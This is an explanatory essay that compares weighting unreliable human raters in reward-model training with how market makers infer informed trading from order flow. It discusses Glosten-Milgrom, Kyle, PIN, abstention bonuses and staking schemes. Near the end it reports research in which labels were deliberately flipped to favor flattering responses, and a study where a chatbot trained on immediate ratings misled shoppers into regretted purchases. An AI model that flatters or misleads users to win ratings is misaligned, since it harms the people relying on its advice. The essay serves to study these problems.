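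The campaigner against medication is another problem case, because this rater is right about ibuprofen and lisinopril but wrong about stopping a statin after a heart attack. A single trust value for this rater could settle near zero. Training would then lose the correct labels and make no use of the wrong ones, even though they are predictable.

One version of REALM gives each rater a separate expertise value for each task. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it with three simulated raters, each reliable on a different one of three question sets. When the raters' errors were random, the largest Flan-T5 trained this way got 61.4% of questions right, compared with 54.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 64.8% for training on the correct answers. The model was given the set each question came from. A pipeline would first have to sort prompts by subject, and it isn't obvious how narrow the subjects should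 be, since a cardiologist may know little about skin disease.

Expertise could instead vary smoothly with the content of the prompt, but Ghiasvand and colleagues leave this extension to future work. Hosseini and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) showed how to use expertise that depends on the situation, but specified it in advance. Czempin and colleagues (2025) learned it from the labels, with no reversed raters. They used a trusted set of comparisons to choose which version of the model to keep.

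Estimating each rater's reliability separately by subject also leaves few labels for each estimate. The average HelpSteer3 rater would have around five labels per subject if they were split across five subjects. A developer could supplement these with data from raters with similar backgrounds, for instance by starting every physician with a higher reliability estimate on medical items.

### When the reward model shares the crowd's mistake

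All these methods judge raters by a model trained on the same raters' comparisons. Cao and colleagues prove that *RE-PO* recovers each rater's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences. If most raters share a mistake, the model will learn it, and raters who disagree will then be scored as less reliable.

The ibuprofen comparisons show how quickly this can happen. Suppose one physician picks the cautious response 95% of the time and nine generalists pick it 20% of the time. Each rater labels the same number of these comparisons, and no two raters label the same one. A model trained on all the labels gives the cautious response a 27.5% chance of being better. If we then apply the *RE-PO* formulas, starting every rater at q = 0.8 and letting the model fit the corrected labels fully in each round, the physician's q falls to 0.62, then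 0.35, then 0.14. From the third round on, q starts below 0.5, so the physician's labels push the model toward the friendly response.

Shared items would not have protected the physician's reliability estimate, because the same majority also biases Dawid-Skene. The reward model can do further harm, however, by extending the generalists' mistake to drug questions that none of them has labeled.

The physician's other work offers some protection. If these comparisons are a small part of it and the model is right about the rest, the physician's q might stay at 0.9. The model would then assign a 77% chance that the physician's label for the cautious response is correct, and that label would push the model strongly toward the right answer. Estimating a separate q for each subject, to account for uneven expertise, would remove this protection and could make a shared mistake harder to correct, because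 the physician's q for this subject would come from the questions where the crowd is wrong.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues support the worry about systematic errors. The researchers tied flipped labels to an item feature unrelated to the true preference, so the errors pulled the model in a consistent direction. The angle between the learned and true preferences, which determines how well the model ranks responses, was 0.591 with ordinary training and 0.566 with reliability weights, compared with 0.153 with correct labels. The weights improved the overall scale of the scores much more than their direction.

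Hosseini and colleagues warn that the same mechanism, flipping a dissenting rater's labels, may overrule a valid minority preference. This is worse than discounting the preference, because the rater's labels then count as votes for the other side. A developer can prevent this flipping on matters of taste by never letting a rater's q fall below 0.5 or β below 0.

For factual questions, the developer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the crowd. *RE-PO* could start from a reward model trained on medical comparisons that physicians have checked, so that the first round rewards the raters who know about the interaction. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead shows users responses from two different language models. If the developer knows that one model usually writes better answers, a user who prefers it no more often than chance is probably not reading closely. This can reveal carelessness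 even when no two users rate the same items, but it can't show that a physician is right to prefer the weaker model's answer on the one question where that answer is correct.

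## How market makers infer informed trading from order flow

A market maker is a dealer who continuously quotes a bid price at which they will buy an asset and a higher ask price at which they will sell it. Like a developer with one label per item, a market maker may see only one order from each customer and can't check what that customer knows.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $1, and the market maker offers to buy or sell at 50 cents. Some customers trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash for a house, and the market maker breaks even with them on average. Other customers know the value, so they buy only when the share is worth $1 and sell only when it is worth $0. The market maker loses 50 cents on each of their trades. If 30 customers in 100 are informed, the market maker loses an average of $15 per 100 trades.

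The market maker can't turn informed customers away because they look like everyone else. But raising the ask and lowering the bid reduces the loss on each informed trade and earns some money from uninformed ones. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this alone produces a gap between the two prices, called the spread, even if the market maker has no running costs and competition keeps their profit at zero.

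### The Glosten-Milgrom model

Touzo, Marsili and Zagier (2020), in *Information thermodynamics of financial markets*, use a simple version of the model. The asset is worth 0 or 1, and traders arrive one at a time to buy or sell one unit. The informed share ν is the fraction of orders that come from traders who know the value. Informed traders buy if the value is 1 and sell if it is 0, while uninformed traders do either with equal probability. This gives

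P(buy if the value is 1) = (1+ν)/2

P(buy if the value is 0) = (1-ν)/2

The market maker knows ν but not the value. If ν is 0.3, the two probabilities are 65% and 35%. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the value is 1 if the next order is a buy:

(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.65

The asset is worth either 1 or 0, so this probability is also its expected value. The market maker therefore sets the ask at 0.65, their estimate of the asset's value after a buy order. The same calculation for a sell order gives a bid of 0.35. Glosten and Milgrom describe these as prices the market maker will not regret after the trade.

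The market maker breaks even at these quotes. Across many such assets, every 100 orders include on average 15 informed buys and 35 uninformed buys. The market maker loses 0.35 on each informed buy, by selling an asset worth 1 for 0.65, and gains 0.15 on each uninformed buy, because those assets are worth 0.5 on average. The losses and gains both total 5.25, so the uninformed buyers pay for the informed buyers' profit. The sell side works the same way. A higher ask would be profitable, but a competitor could undercut it.

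If the first trader buys, the market maker raises the probability that the value is 1 to 0.65. Repeating the calculation then gives an ask of about 0.78 and a bid of 0.50. If the next trader sells, the two orders cancel out and the probability returns to 0.50.

### Prices converge while traders stay anonymous

Each buy multiplies the odds that the value is 1 by (1+ν)/(1-ν), or 1.86 in this example, and each sell divides them by the same number. The quotes therefore depend only on how many more buys than sells have arrived:

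| Buys minus sells | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.922 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.976 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.009 |

If the value is 1, buys exceed sells by 0.3 per order on average. After ten orders, the market maker still considers the wrong value more likely about 9% of the time, and it needs about 27 orders on average to become more than 99% sure of the right one. With enough orders, the bid and ask prices both converge on the true value.

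The market maker learns the value from the orders without learning which traders knew it. After the first buy order, the chance that the buyer is informed is still 30%. Even when the market maker is sure that the value is 1, the chance that any given buyer was informed is only 46%, because uninformed traders place 35 of every 65 buy orders. The market maker could then conclude that every seller was uninformed, but only because informed traders in this model never make mistakes.

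With an informed share of 0.1, the spread starts at only 0.10, but the market maker needs about 230 orders to become 99% sure. Touzo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the informed traders' total expected gain. In this example, the limit is 1.7 when the informed share is 0.3 and 6.3 when it is 0.1, and the actual expected gains are about 1.6 and 6.2. A smaller informed share leads to a larger total gain because prices take longer to approach the asset's true value, but the cost to each uninformed trader is lower.

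Uninformed traders in this version accept any price. In Glosten and Milgrom's original model, they can leave if the spread is too wide, which can shut down the market. Suppose uninformed buyers will pay up to 0.70 for an asset worth 0.50 on average. If the informed share is 0.3, the ask is 0.65 and they stay. If it is 0.5, the ask would have to be 0.75, so they would leave. Every remaining buyer would then be informed, and the market maker could break even only with an ask of 1, at which nobody can gain by buying. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market tends to stay closed, because the market maker learns nothing without orders. They suggest that everyone could be better off if the market maker took losses on some trades and recovered them on others.

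*Axiomatic Market Making* (Feys, 2025) derives a similar threshold from conditions that any reasonable quoting rule should meet. In its formula, the spread is the sum of two parts, both proportional to the market maker's uncertainty about the value. One part covers the cost of holding inventory and shrinks as trades become more frequent. The other grows in proportion to the informed share. Trading stops when the spread exceeds the widest that customers will tolerate.

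### The Kyle model

Informed traders in the Glosten-Milgrom example trade one unit and don't try to hide. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, models a single insider who knows the asset's value and decides how much to trade. The insider submits an order of x shares at the same time as the uninformed traders, whose combined order u is random. The market maker sees only the total, x + u, and sets the price at

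price = p0 + λ(x+u)

Here p0 is the asset's expected value before trading, and λ is the price impact, meaning how far the price moves for each share bought.

If the value is v, the insider expects to gain v - p0 - λx on each of the x shares. A larger order earns this gain on more shares but pushes up the price, and the best size is x = (v-p0)/(2λ). The market maker knows that the insider reasons this way and chooses λ so that the price equals the asset's expected value given the total order. When v and u follow normal distributions, the two conditions together give

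λ = σv/(2σu)

where σv is the standard deviation of the asset's value before trading, which measures how much the insider may know that the market maker doesn't, and σu is the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' combined order.

Suppose p0 is $50, σv is $4 and σu is 1,000 shares. λ is then 0.2 cents per share, so an order of 1,000 shares moves the price by $2. If the insider knows that the asset is worth $54, they do best by buying 1,000 shares, for which they expect to pay $52 each and make $2,000. Buying 2,000 shares would push the expected price to $54 and leave no expected profit, while buying 500 would make an expected $1,500.

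An insider's typical order is about as large as the uninformed traders' combined order, so the market maker can't separate the two. One round of trading halves the variance in the market maker's estimate of the value. If uninformed trading doubles, the price impact halves and the insider trades twice as much. The insider's profit doubles, but the price is just as informative as before.

With many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the purchase across them, because a large early order would raise the price of all the later ones. When the rounds are almost continuous, the insider's information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price fully reflects it by the end of trading.

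### Estimating the informed share

The market maker in the Glosten-Milgrom model knows the share of informed traders, but a real one has to estimate it. Glosten and Milgrom suggest looking at whether the price tends to fall back after a purchase at the ask. It tends to do so if the spread only covers running costs, because the purchase then carries no information about the asset's value, but not if the spread comes from informed trading. In the example, after a first buy at 0.65, the next trade is at 0.775 with probability 54.5% and at 0.50 with probability 45.5%, so the expected next price is still 0.65. However, they note that a market maker can't use this clue alone to measure how much of the spread comes from informed trading, and would also need to know how much public news arrives between trades.

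*Liquidity, Information, and Infrequently Traded Stocks* (Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman, 1996) proposed a method that uses only the daily numbers of buy and sell orders. Each day has a hidden type. With probability α, some traders receive private news before trading starts. Uninformed traders place an average of ε buys and ε sells every day. Informed traders add an average of μ buys on a good-news day or μ sells on a bad-news day. The actual counts follow Poisson distributions with these averages.

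The probability of informed trading, or PIN, is the expected number of informed orders divided by the expected number of all orders:

PIN = αμ/(αμ+2ε)

For example, suppose α is 0.4, μ is 30 and ε is 40, and that good and bad news are equally common:

| Type of day | Probability | Average buys | Average sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Good news | 20% | 70 | 40 |
| Bad news | 20% | 40 | 70 |

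Informed traders place 0.4 × 30 = 12 of the 92 orders on an average day, so the probability of informed trading (PIN) is 0.13. If the asset is worth 1 after good news, 0 after bad news and 0.5 without news, the break-even spread on the day's first trade is also 0.13.

A researcher sees only the counts and searches for the values of α, μ and ε that make a year of counts most probable. Roughly, the balanced days determine ε, the excess orders on one-sided days determine μ, and the share of one-sided days determines α. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a given day had private news. In this example, it is 42% for a day with 55 buys and 42 sells, and over 99% for a day with 65 buys and 42 sells.

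Easley, Kiefer and colleagues applied the method to stocks on the New York Stock Exchange and found that informed trading was less likely in stocks with high trading volume.

### Busy days and split orders

In the same example, PIN's formulas give a 99.7% probability of private news on a day with 65 buys and 65 sells, even though such balanced orders show no sign of good or bad news. The model assumes that uninformed trading has the same average every day, so only private news can explain a large increase in orders.

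Duarte, Hu and Young (2018), in *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival*, show that this happens with real stocks. They fitted the model to New York Stock Exchange data from 1993 to 2012 and found that actual buy and sell counts had about 550 times the variance that the model implied. For Exxon-Mobil in 2012, the fitted model implied that 95% of days without private news would have between 61,779 and 62,759 trades, but 95% of all days actually had between 34,960 and 103,778.

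The model therefore assigns a high probability of private news to busy days. For the median stock, a single indicator of whether the day's trading was above average explained 59% of the daily variation in that probability. Adding order imbalance, price changes and other plausible signs of private information explained hardly any more. An extended model with two levels of uninformed trading did only slightly better.

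Duarte and colleagues had more success with two alternatives. One lets the level of uninformed trading vary continuously from day to day, and the other uses price changes as well as orders. Trading volume explained no more than 10% of the variation in either model's daily probabilities for the median stock. They also checked the models against 32,944 trades by company insiders who didn't trade on a regular yearly schedule and so were more likely to be acting on private information. Both models looked promising, and the one using price changes did somewhat better.

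A broader objection, made in *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008), is that the simple Glosten-Milgrom model treats orders as independent once the value is fixed. Large funds split their trades into many small orders, sometimes over weeks or months, whether or not they have private information, and this produces long runs of buys or sells. In the earlier example, a fund with no private information that bought ten units in a row would push the estimated value from 0.5 to 0.998.

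Bouchaud and colleagues argue that an order's effect on the price depends on how predictable the order is, and that highly predictable orders have little effect. This view can explain spreads and price impact without dividing traders into informed and uninformed. If this view is right, a large price impact is weak evidence of private information, though Bouchaud and colleagues don't deny that such information exists.

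### Market makers that learn as they quote

A market maker who updates by Bayes' rule can become too sure of an old value. In the earlier example with an informed share of 0.3, suppose the value is 1 for 100 orders and then changes to 0. By then, the market maker has seen about 30 more buys than sells and needs about another 100 orders to return to even odds. Until the bid falls, the market maker pays almost 1 for a worthless asset each time an informed trader sells.

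*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) addresses this problem for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. It builds on an earlier algorithm whose recovery time after a second change in value grew exponentially with the time before that change.

The market maker BMM tracks an estimate of the value and its uncertainty about that estimate. It repeatedly compares how well its current uncertainty and a larger uncertainty explain recent trades. When the larger one fits better, BMM widens its spread and gives new orders more influence on the price. But a chance run of similar orders can trigger the same response when nothing has changed. Using a longer window of recent trades reduces these false alarms but slows the reaction to real changes.

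Brahma and colleagues tested BMM against the logarithmic market scoring rule, a popular formula that sets the price from the net number of contracts sold. People watched a point move on a screen and traded in two markets at once, one on its horizontal movement and one on its vertical movement. Each algorithm ran one market, so both traded with the same people. BMM gave more stable prices and smaller expected losses, and trading was about as easy under both. However, BMM has no guaranteed limit on its losses, unlike the scoring rule, which matters if traders try to exploit it.

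In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (2026), Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train simulated market makers that competed with one another and had different amounts of information. Informed orders hurt them most when informed trading was rare. As informed trading became more common, profits generally rose, though not at every step. The likely reason is that prices reached the true value sooner, as they do in the Glosten-Milgrom model when the share of informed traders is larger.

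### Tests on trades known to be informed

Researchers rarely know which trades were informed, so they can't easily check these measures. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, checked them using a US disclosure rule. Investors who acquire more than 5% of a company's shares and want to influence its management must file a Schedule 13D within ten days, listing their trades over the previous 60 days. Before filing, these investors know that they are building a stake and plan to push for changes, which is valuable information the market doesn't have.

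The 2012 working paper by Collin-Dufresne and Fos covers 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. Share prices rose by about 6% more than the market around the filing, and the average filer gained $1.13 million on a $30 million stake. The filers' share of trading rose from about 5% to between 10% and 15% as the filing approached, so there should have been enough informed trading for a good measure to detect.

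The standard measures of informed trading were lower on days when the filers traded. Measured price impact was almost 30% below the sample average, and Amihud's illiquidity measure, which compares price changes with the amount of money traded, was more than 45% lower. PIN and estimates of Kyle's λ were also lower. Yet prices rose on those days, so the purchases did seem to affect them.

One explanation in Fos's summary of the research is that the filers had time to wait, so they bought when there was a lot of uninformed trading to hide among. In Kyle's formula, more uninformed trading (a larger σu) means a smaller price impact (λ), so a filer can buy more shares while the measured price impact falls.

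The filers also used limit orders extensively. These orders wait at a stated price until someone accepts it, so a filer who buys this way receives the spread instead of paying it. PIN adds to the problem because it classifies each trade by who initiated it. When a seller accepts a filer's waiting offer to buy, PIN counts the informed purchase as a sell.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos cite an earlier case with the same result. In a 1992 study, Cornell and Sirri used court records to identify illegal insider trades before Anheuser-Busch's 1982 takeover of a baking company, and found that the shares became easier to trade while the insiders were active.

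Ahern, in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, tested standard measures on many illegal insider trades, separating information that would soon become public from information that would stay private for longer. Only two measures reliably predicted insider trading when the information was short-lived: the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and the effective spread, which is based on how far trade prices are from the midpoint between the bid and the ask. None of the measures worked for long-lived information, because insiders avoided times when trading was expensive. This fits the results for the Schedule 13D filers, whose information was also long-lived.

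### Detectors trained on known cases

If informed traders choose when and how to trade, a detector might learn their habits from examples. Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, trained a machine-learning model on trades known to be informed. Their measure rises before earnings reports, mergers and news announcements. They attribute its success to learning how informed trading interacts with volume and volatility. Such a detector can allow for the possibility that informed traders prefer busy days without treating every busy day as informed.

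The training cases also limit the measure, because researchers know about informed trades only when traders disclose them or get caught, and traders who avoid both may behave differently. According to Bogousslavsky's *Data* page, which provides a daily score for each stock, the scores are meant for studying changes within a stock over time.

Another approach looks at how market makers and others who offer to trade respond to the risk of informed trading. They normally undercut one another by offering slightly better prices than the current best, but this becomes riskier when the next customer may be informed. *Detecting Informed Trading Risk from Undercutting Activity* (2026) measures how far undercutting weakens as a result. The measure works within a single trading day and is designed to be unrelated to how easy the stock is to trade, which misled the standard measures in the Schedule 13D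 test. It still relies on market makers noticing the risk, which patient insiders try to prevent.

*Cross sectional identification of private information* (2025) multiplies Kyle's price impact by the order imbalance. The reasoning is that uninformed traders tend to put off trading when high price impact makes it expensive, so an imbalance at such a time is more likely to come from informed ones. The measure peaks when company insiders trade and rises before merger announcements. It could miss investors like the Schedule 13D filers, who bought when price impact was low.

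## Comparing market makers with rater models

A market maker reading orders and a developer reading labels can use the same formula. In the Glosten-Milgrom model with an informed share of ν, each order points the right way with probability

p = (1+ν)/2

An order therefore behaves like a label from a one-coin rater with accuracy p. Solving for the informed share gives ν = 2p-1, the same score that gave Ana's, Ben's and Dina's accuracies from their agreement rates. An informed share of 0.3 corresponds to a rater who is right 65% of the time, and Ana, who is right 90% of the time, corresponds to a market in which 80% of orders are informed.

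The updates match too. A label adds ln(p/(1-p)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports, and substituting for p gives

ln(p/(1-p)) = ln((1+ν)/(1-ν))

The right-hand side is the amount a buy order adds to the log-odds that the asset is worth 1. When ν is 0.3, both sides equal 0.62. If a market maker starts from even odds and sees three more buys than sells, the probability that the asset is worth 1 rises to 86.5%. Starting from the same odds, three more "error" than "no error" labels from raters who are right 65% of the time raise the probability of an error to 86.5% too.

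The comparison also covers people who push away from the correct answer. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey, 2026) attributes each change in a market's log-odds to one of three hidden types of trader. Informed traders push the price toward the truth, noise traders push it in no particular direction, and manipulators push it away from the truth. These types correspond to raters whose accuracy is above, at and below 50%. The model needs the assumption that informed traders push toward the truth, because reversing both the outcome and the direction of the push would explain the price history equally well. Developers face the same ambiguity with raters.

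### PIN and Dawid-Skene

The methods for estimating who is informed also resemble each other. PIN and Dawid-Skene both add up the probability of the data over possibilities that nobody observed:

PIN: P(a day's orders) = sum over day types of P(type) × P(orders if the day is of that type)

Dawid-Skene: P(an item's labels) = sum over answers of P(answer) × P(labels if that answer is true)

Without an answer key, PIN and Dawid-Skene both find the parameters that make the observed data from all days or items together most probable. But PIN describes a whole pool of traders with one number, while Dawid-Skene gives each rater a table of error rates.

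A developer with anonymous labels could calculate something like PIN. If raters follow the one-coin model with independent errors, two labels from randomly chosen raters agree with probability (1+ν²)/2, where ν is the pool's average score. Agreement on 54.5% of items would imply that ν is 0.3, but the developer would not know which raters are good.

PIN also uses the number of orders as evidence, because informed traders place none on days without news. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) credits Easley and O'Hara with showing in 1987 that a trade's size carries information, since informed traders want to trade more when their information is more valuable, and in 1992 that an absence of trading does too. A rater who must give one label per item can't express confidence by giving more labels or ignorance by giving none.

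### Where the two problems differ

Prediction-market contracts eventually pay out, so a market maker who misjudges what share of traders are informed loses money and can correct the estimate. A developer who trusts the wrong raters may never find out, especially if the same raters also judge the trained model.

Some market designers have tried to do without a payout based on real outcomes by settling contracts at the market's own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a contract has no fundamental value, so its price is a bubble. It describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organizers settled at the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this is little evidence about markets without an outcome-based payout, because the traders had expected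 to be paid on the real results.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, offer a more careful design. People give forecasts one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones, and the market has a fixed chance of ending after every forecast. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else earns more the further they moved the forecast toward the final one, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most. Suppose someone raises the probability from 50% to 65% and the final forecast is 90%. They earn

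0.9 × ln(0.65/0.50) + 0.1 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.20

If the final forecast returns to 50%, they lose 0.05. The paper proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have conditionally independent information. The paper includes no experiment, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the evidence on related mechanisms as limited and mixed.

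Traders also risk their own money. Someone who knows nothing about an asset loses part of the spread on average, so they have a reason not to trade unless they need to. Raters usually get paid per label, so a generalist who has never heard of lisinopril earns as much for guessing as a physician does for knowing the answer, and earns nothing for skipping the item. The developer therefore has to filter out guesses that a market would have partly deterred.

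Developers usually know who gave each label, while many exchanges hide who placed each order. Suppose 30% of raters always know the answer and 70% flip coins. Each label is then right 65% of the time, and if the labels are anonymous, the majority vote of five raters is right 76% of the time. A developer who has learned which raters know the answer can get it whenever at least one of them is among the five, which happens 83% of the time. Guessing on the remaining items brings the total to 92%.

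Some market makers have this advantage too. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) studied about 462,000 euro-dollar trades by six clients of a currency broker that knows its clients. It predicted which trades would be "toxic", meaning that the client could close the trade at a profit within a set time. Predictions were much worse without information about the client. A single model for all clients, with each client's history as an input, also predicted better than a separate model for each, because some clients had too few trades to learn from. Developers with many raters and few labels from each have the same reason to pool data across raters.

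The market maker has an easier goal, though. An ask of 0.65 breaks even if 65% of the assets sold at that price turn out to be worth 1. If a developer turns the same evidence into a definite label, that label will be wrong 35% of the time. Training on the probability would do less damage, but the model still wouldn't learn which answer is right. The developer also has to pay for every extra label, whereas the market maker gets further orders at no charge.

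A market automatically rewards knowledge, because informed traders profit at the expense of uninformed ones. Brahma and colleagues point out that informed traders won't trade if there is nobody less informed to profit from, so operators of prediction markets often accept a loss. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, starting from a price of 0.5, that loss is at most b × ln 2, where the operator chooses b. With contracts that pay $1 and b set to 100, the operator can lose at most about $69.

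Informed raters often earn the same as everyone else on the project. A generalist who spends ten minutes reading about drug interactions before answering may earn less per hour than one who guesses. A pipeline that identifies informed raters and pays everyone the same can use what those raters already know, but it gives nobody a reason to learn more.

### Updating after each label

A market maker revises the price after every order. A developer could similarly revise the probability that an answer is right after every label, and stop buying labels for that item once the probability is high enough. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time and the developer stops when one answer is five votes ahead. That answer will be right about 96% of the time, after an average of 15 labels. If the developer bought the same number of labels for every item, it would take about 30 per item to reach the same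 accuracy.

This requires a reasonable estimate of accuracy before the labels arrive, independent errors, and a system that can quickly send an item out again. The developer could update each rater's reliability in the same way. As with Brahma and colleagues' market maker, giving recent labels more weight would help the developer notice sooner when a rater is tired or exploiting a good reputation, but would cause more false alarms.

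The trust-or-flip method from Hosseini and colleagues updates trust after each label, and it worked with simulated raters. In the currency study, the broker got the best results from a neural network that updated after each trade's outcome. The logistic regression and random forests stayed fixed during the main test, so some of the network's advantage may have come from updating. The broker learned the outcome of each trade within seconds, but a developer wouldn't get feedback that quickly.

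### Moving less on labels from an unknown pool

A market maker who thinks few orders are informed moves the price less after each order. Similarly, a developer could weight a new rater's labels based on the accuracy of the pool the rater came from. If vetted raters are right 90% of the time and users who click a thumbs-up are right 65% of the time, their first labels would have weights of 2.20 and 0.62.

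The weight would then change with the rater's own record. If 30% of users always know the answer and the rest flip coins, a user who matches five trusted answers in a row has a 93% chance of being in the first group. That user's weight rises to 3.35, higher than a new vetted rater's.

The developer would need some trusted answers or overlapping labels from each pool, and each pool's members would need to be reasonably alike. The shared model's success in the currency study supports the general idea of combining a pool's data with an individual's history, but the study didn't test this on preference data, where pools may also differ in their values.

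### Letting raters abstain

Developers could let raters skip items, just as uninformed traders can stay out of a market. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of responses. But raters who are paid only for answers will still tend to guess.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a bonus that makes skipping worthwhile. The developer chooses a confidence threshold T and mixes in gold questions that raters can't identify. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With a threshold of 75%, three gold questions and a maximum bonus of $1, the payments are:

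| Result on the gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three right | $1.00 |
| Two right, one skipped | $0.75 |
| One right, two skipped | $0.56 |
| Three skipped | $0.42 |
| Any wrong | $0 |

Answering a gold question with confidence c multiplies the expected bonus by c/T, which is more than 1 only if c is above the threshold T. Guessing on three yes/no questions earns 12.5 cents on average, compared with 42 cents for skipping all three.

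Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives raters the right incentive while paying only the minimum to someone whose every attempted gold answer is wrong. They also prove that the developer must pay more than the minimum to people who skip everything, because otherwise a rater who was unsure of every question would do better to guess.

Shah and Zhou tested the skip rule in nine tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online jobs. For each task, 35 people worked under each of three payment systems: ordinary pay per correct answer, the skip rule, and a version that also asked for confidence levels. Both new systems produced far fewer errors among attempted questions, at a similar or lower cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, they also combined the labels by majority vote. The skip rule usually reduced the error rate, often by half or more, even though it left fewer labels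 to combine.

They call the experiments preliminary because people had little time to understand the rule or look for ways around it. The questions also had definite answers, such as whether a photo showed the Golden Gate Bridge. For preference comparisons, the rule would work only on items with trustworthy gold answers. It also can't stop people from answering when they are confidently wrong, such as a generalist who is sure that ibuprofen and lisinopril are safe together.

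Skips could also be useful data. If most generalists skip a question that physicians answer, the question probably needs expertise, and the developer could send similar questions straight to physicians. But the developer would have to record a skip as a separate response, because treating it as a missing label would discard this information.

### Asking raters to stake money

Shah and Zhou put a bonus at risk because crowdsourcing platforms don't let developers impose penalties. A mechanism closer to a market would require raters to deposit their own money.

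Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, propose two ways to do this. In the first, a sponsor commits to a test set and reveals a random tenth of it at the start, so that participants can check that its answers are sensible. Contributors make a deposit and submit data, and the model updates after each submission. At the end, the sponsor reveals the rest of the test set, and each contributor receives

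payment = deposit + test loss before their data - test loss after their data

If a contributor's data reduces the loss from 0.40 to 0.38, they gain 0.02, and if it instead raises it to 0.43, they lose 0.03. Gains minus losses add up to the model's total improvement, so this scheme pays for information much as a subsidized prediction market does. However, it needs a trusted test set, and a single preference label would change a large reward model too little to measure reliably.

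The second scheme needs no test set. Contributors get their deposits back if the model's prediction still matches their label after a waiting period, such as a week. If it doesn't, contributors whose earlier labels passed this check can claim part of the deposit.

In *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris (2020) simulated the second scheme with simple classifiers for fake news, sports activities and film reviews. An honest contributor, who was almost always right, made money on every dataset, while a saboteur who reversed every label lost money. On the sports data, one classifier's accuracy dropped sharply several times before recovering.

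The simulation's setup made it easy to reward honesty. The honest contributor could submit data six times as often as the saboteur, and the model started out fairly accurate because it had already been trained on a tenth of the data. If the starting model had been wrong about ibuprofen in the same way as the generalists, the physician could have lost deposits to them.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses stakes in a system for checking AI reasoning, and lists data annotation as another application. Votes count in proportion to the stake behind them, and the paper proves that under its assumptions honest reviewers profit while malicious ones lose money. Stakes would be harder to justify for ordinary raters. Those with little savings might be unable to join, or might avoid difficult items because an honest mistake could cost them a day's pay. Weighting votes by stake would also give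 more influence to richer raters, who aren't necessarily better informed.

### Using delayed outcomes in place of ground truth

A developer could also wait for better evidence and score earlier labels against it, just as later prices show which trades were well informed. The evidence could come from an expert's review of some items or from what happens when people use the model's answers.

Raters can't tell which items experts will review if the developer picks those items after the raters submit their labels. But checking each rater this way takes many expert labels, so the developer needs to learn more from each one.

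Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this by estimating how each training label affects a reward model's loss on a small trusted set. The estimate avoids retraining the model without the label:

influence = -gv × H⁻¹ × gi

Here gi is the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases the loss on label i fastest, gv is the same for the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. A developer could add up these values for each rater, although Min and colleagues scored labels rather than raters.

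They reversed some labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to favor long or flattering responses, and their method detected the reversed labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection did. They then applied it to the original labels, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. This is a modest result, because according to a figure cited by Wu, researchers disagreed with 37% of the dataset's labels overall. Another experiment used the scores to help a simulated non-expert imitate a simulated expert.

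Results in use can reveal problems that raters can't see at the time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping chatbots with feedback from a simulated customer. One learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. In a study with 200 people, participants rated a chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirements, and rated the chatbot again:

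| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

With the first chatbot, immediate ratings had no detectable relationship to how good the purchase was. Scoring raters by their agreement with immediate user feedback could therefore reward them for believing the same false claims that users did. Liang and colleagues used outcomes to train and compare chatbots, but didn't test whether outcomes can identify reliable raters. A developer could test this by checking whose first ratings best predict the later ones.

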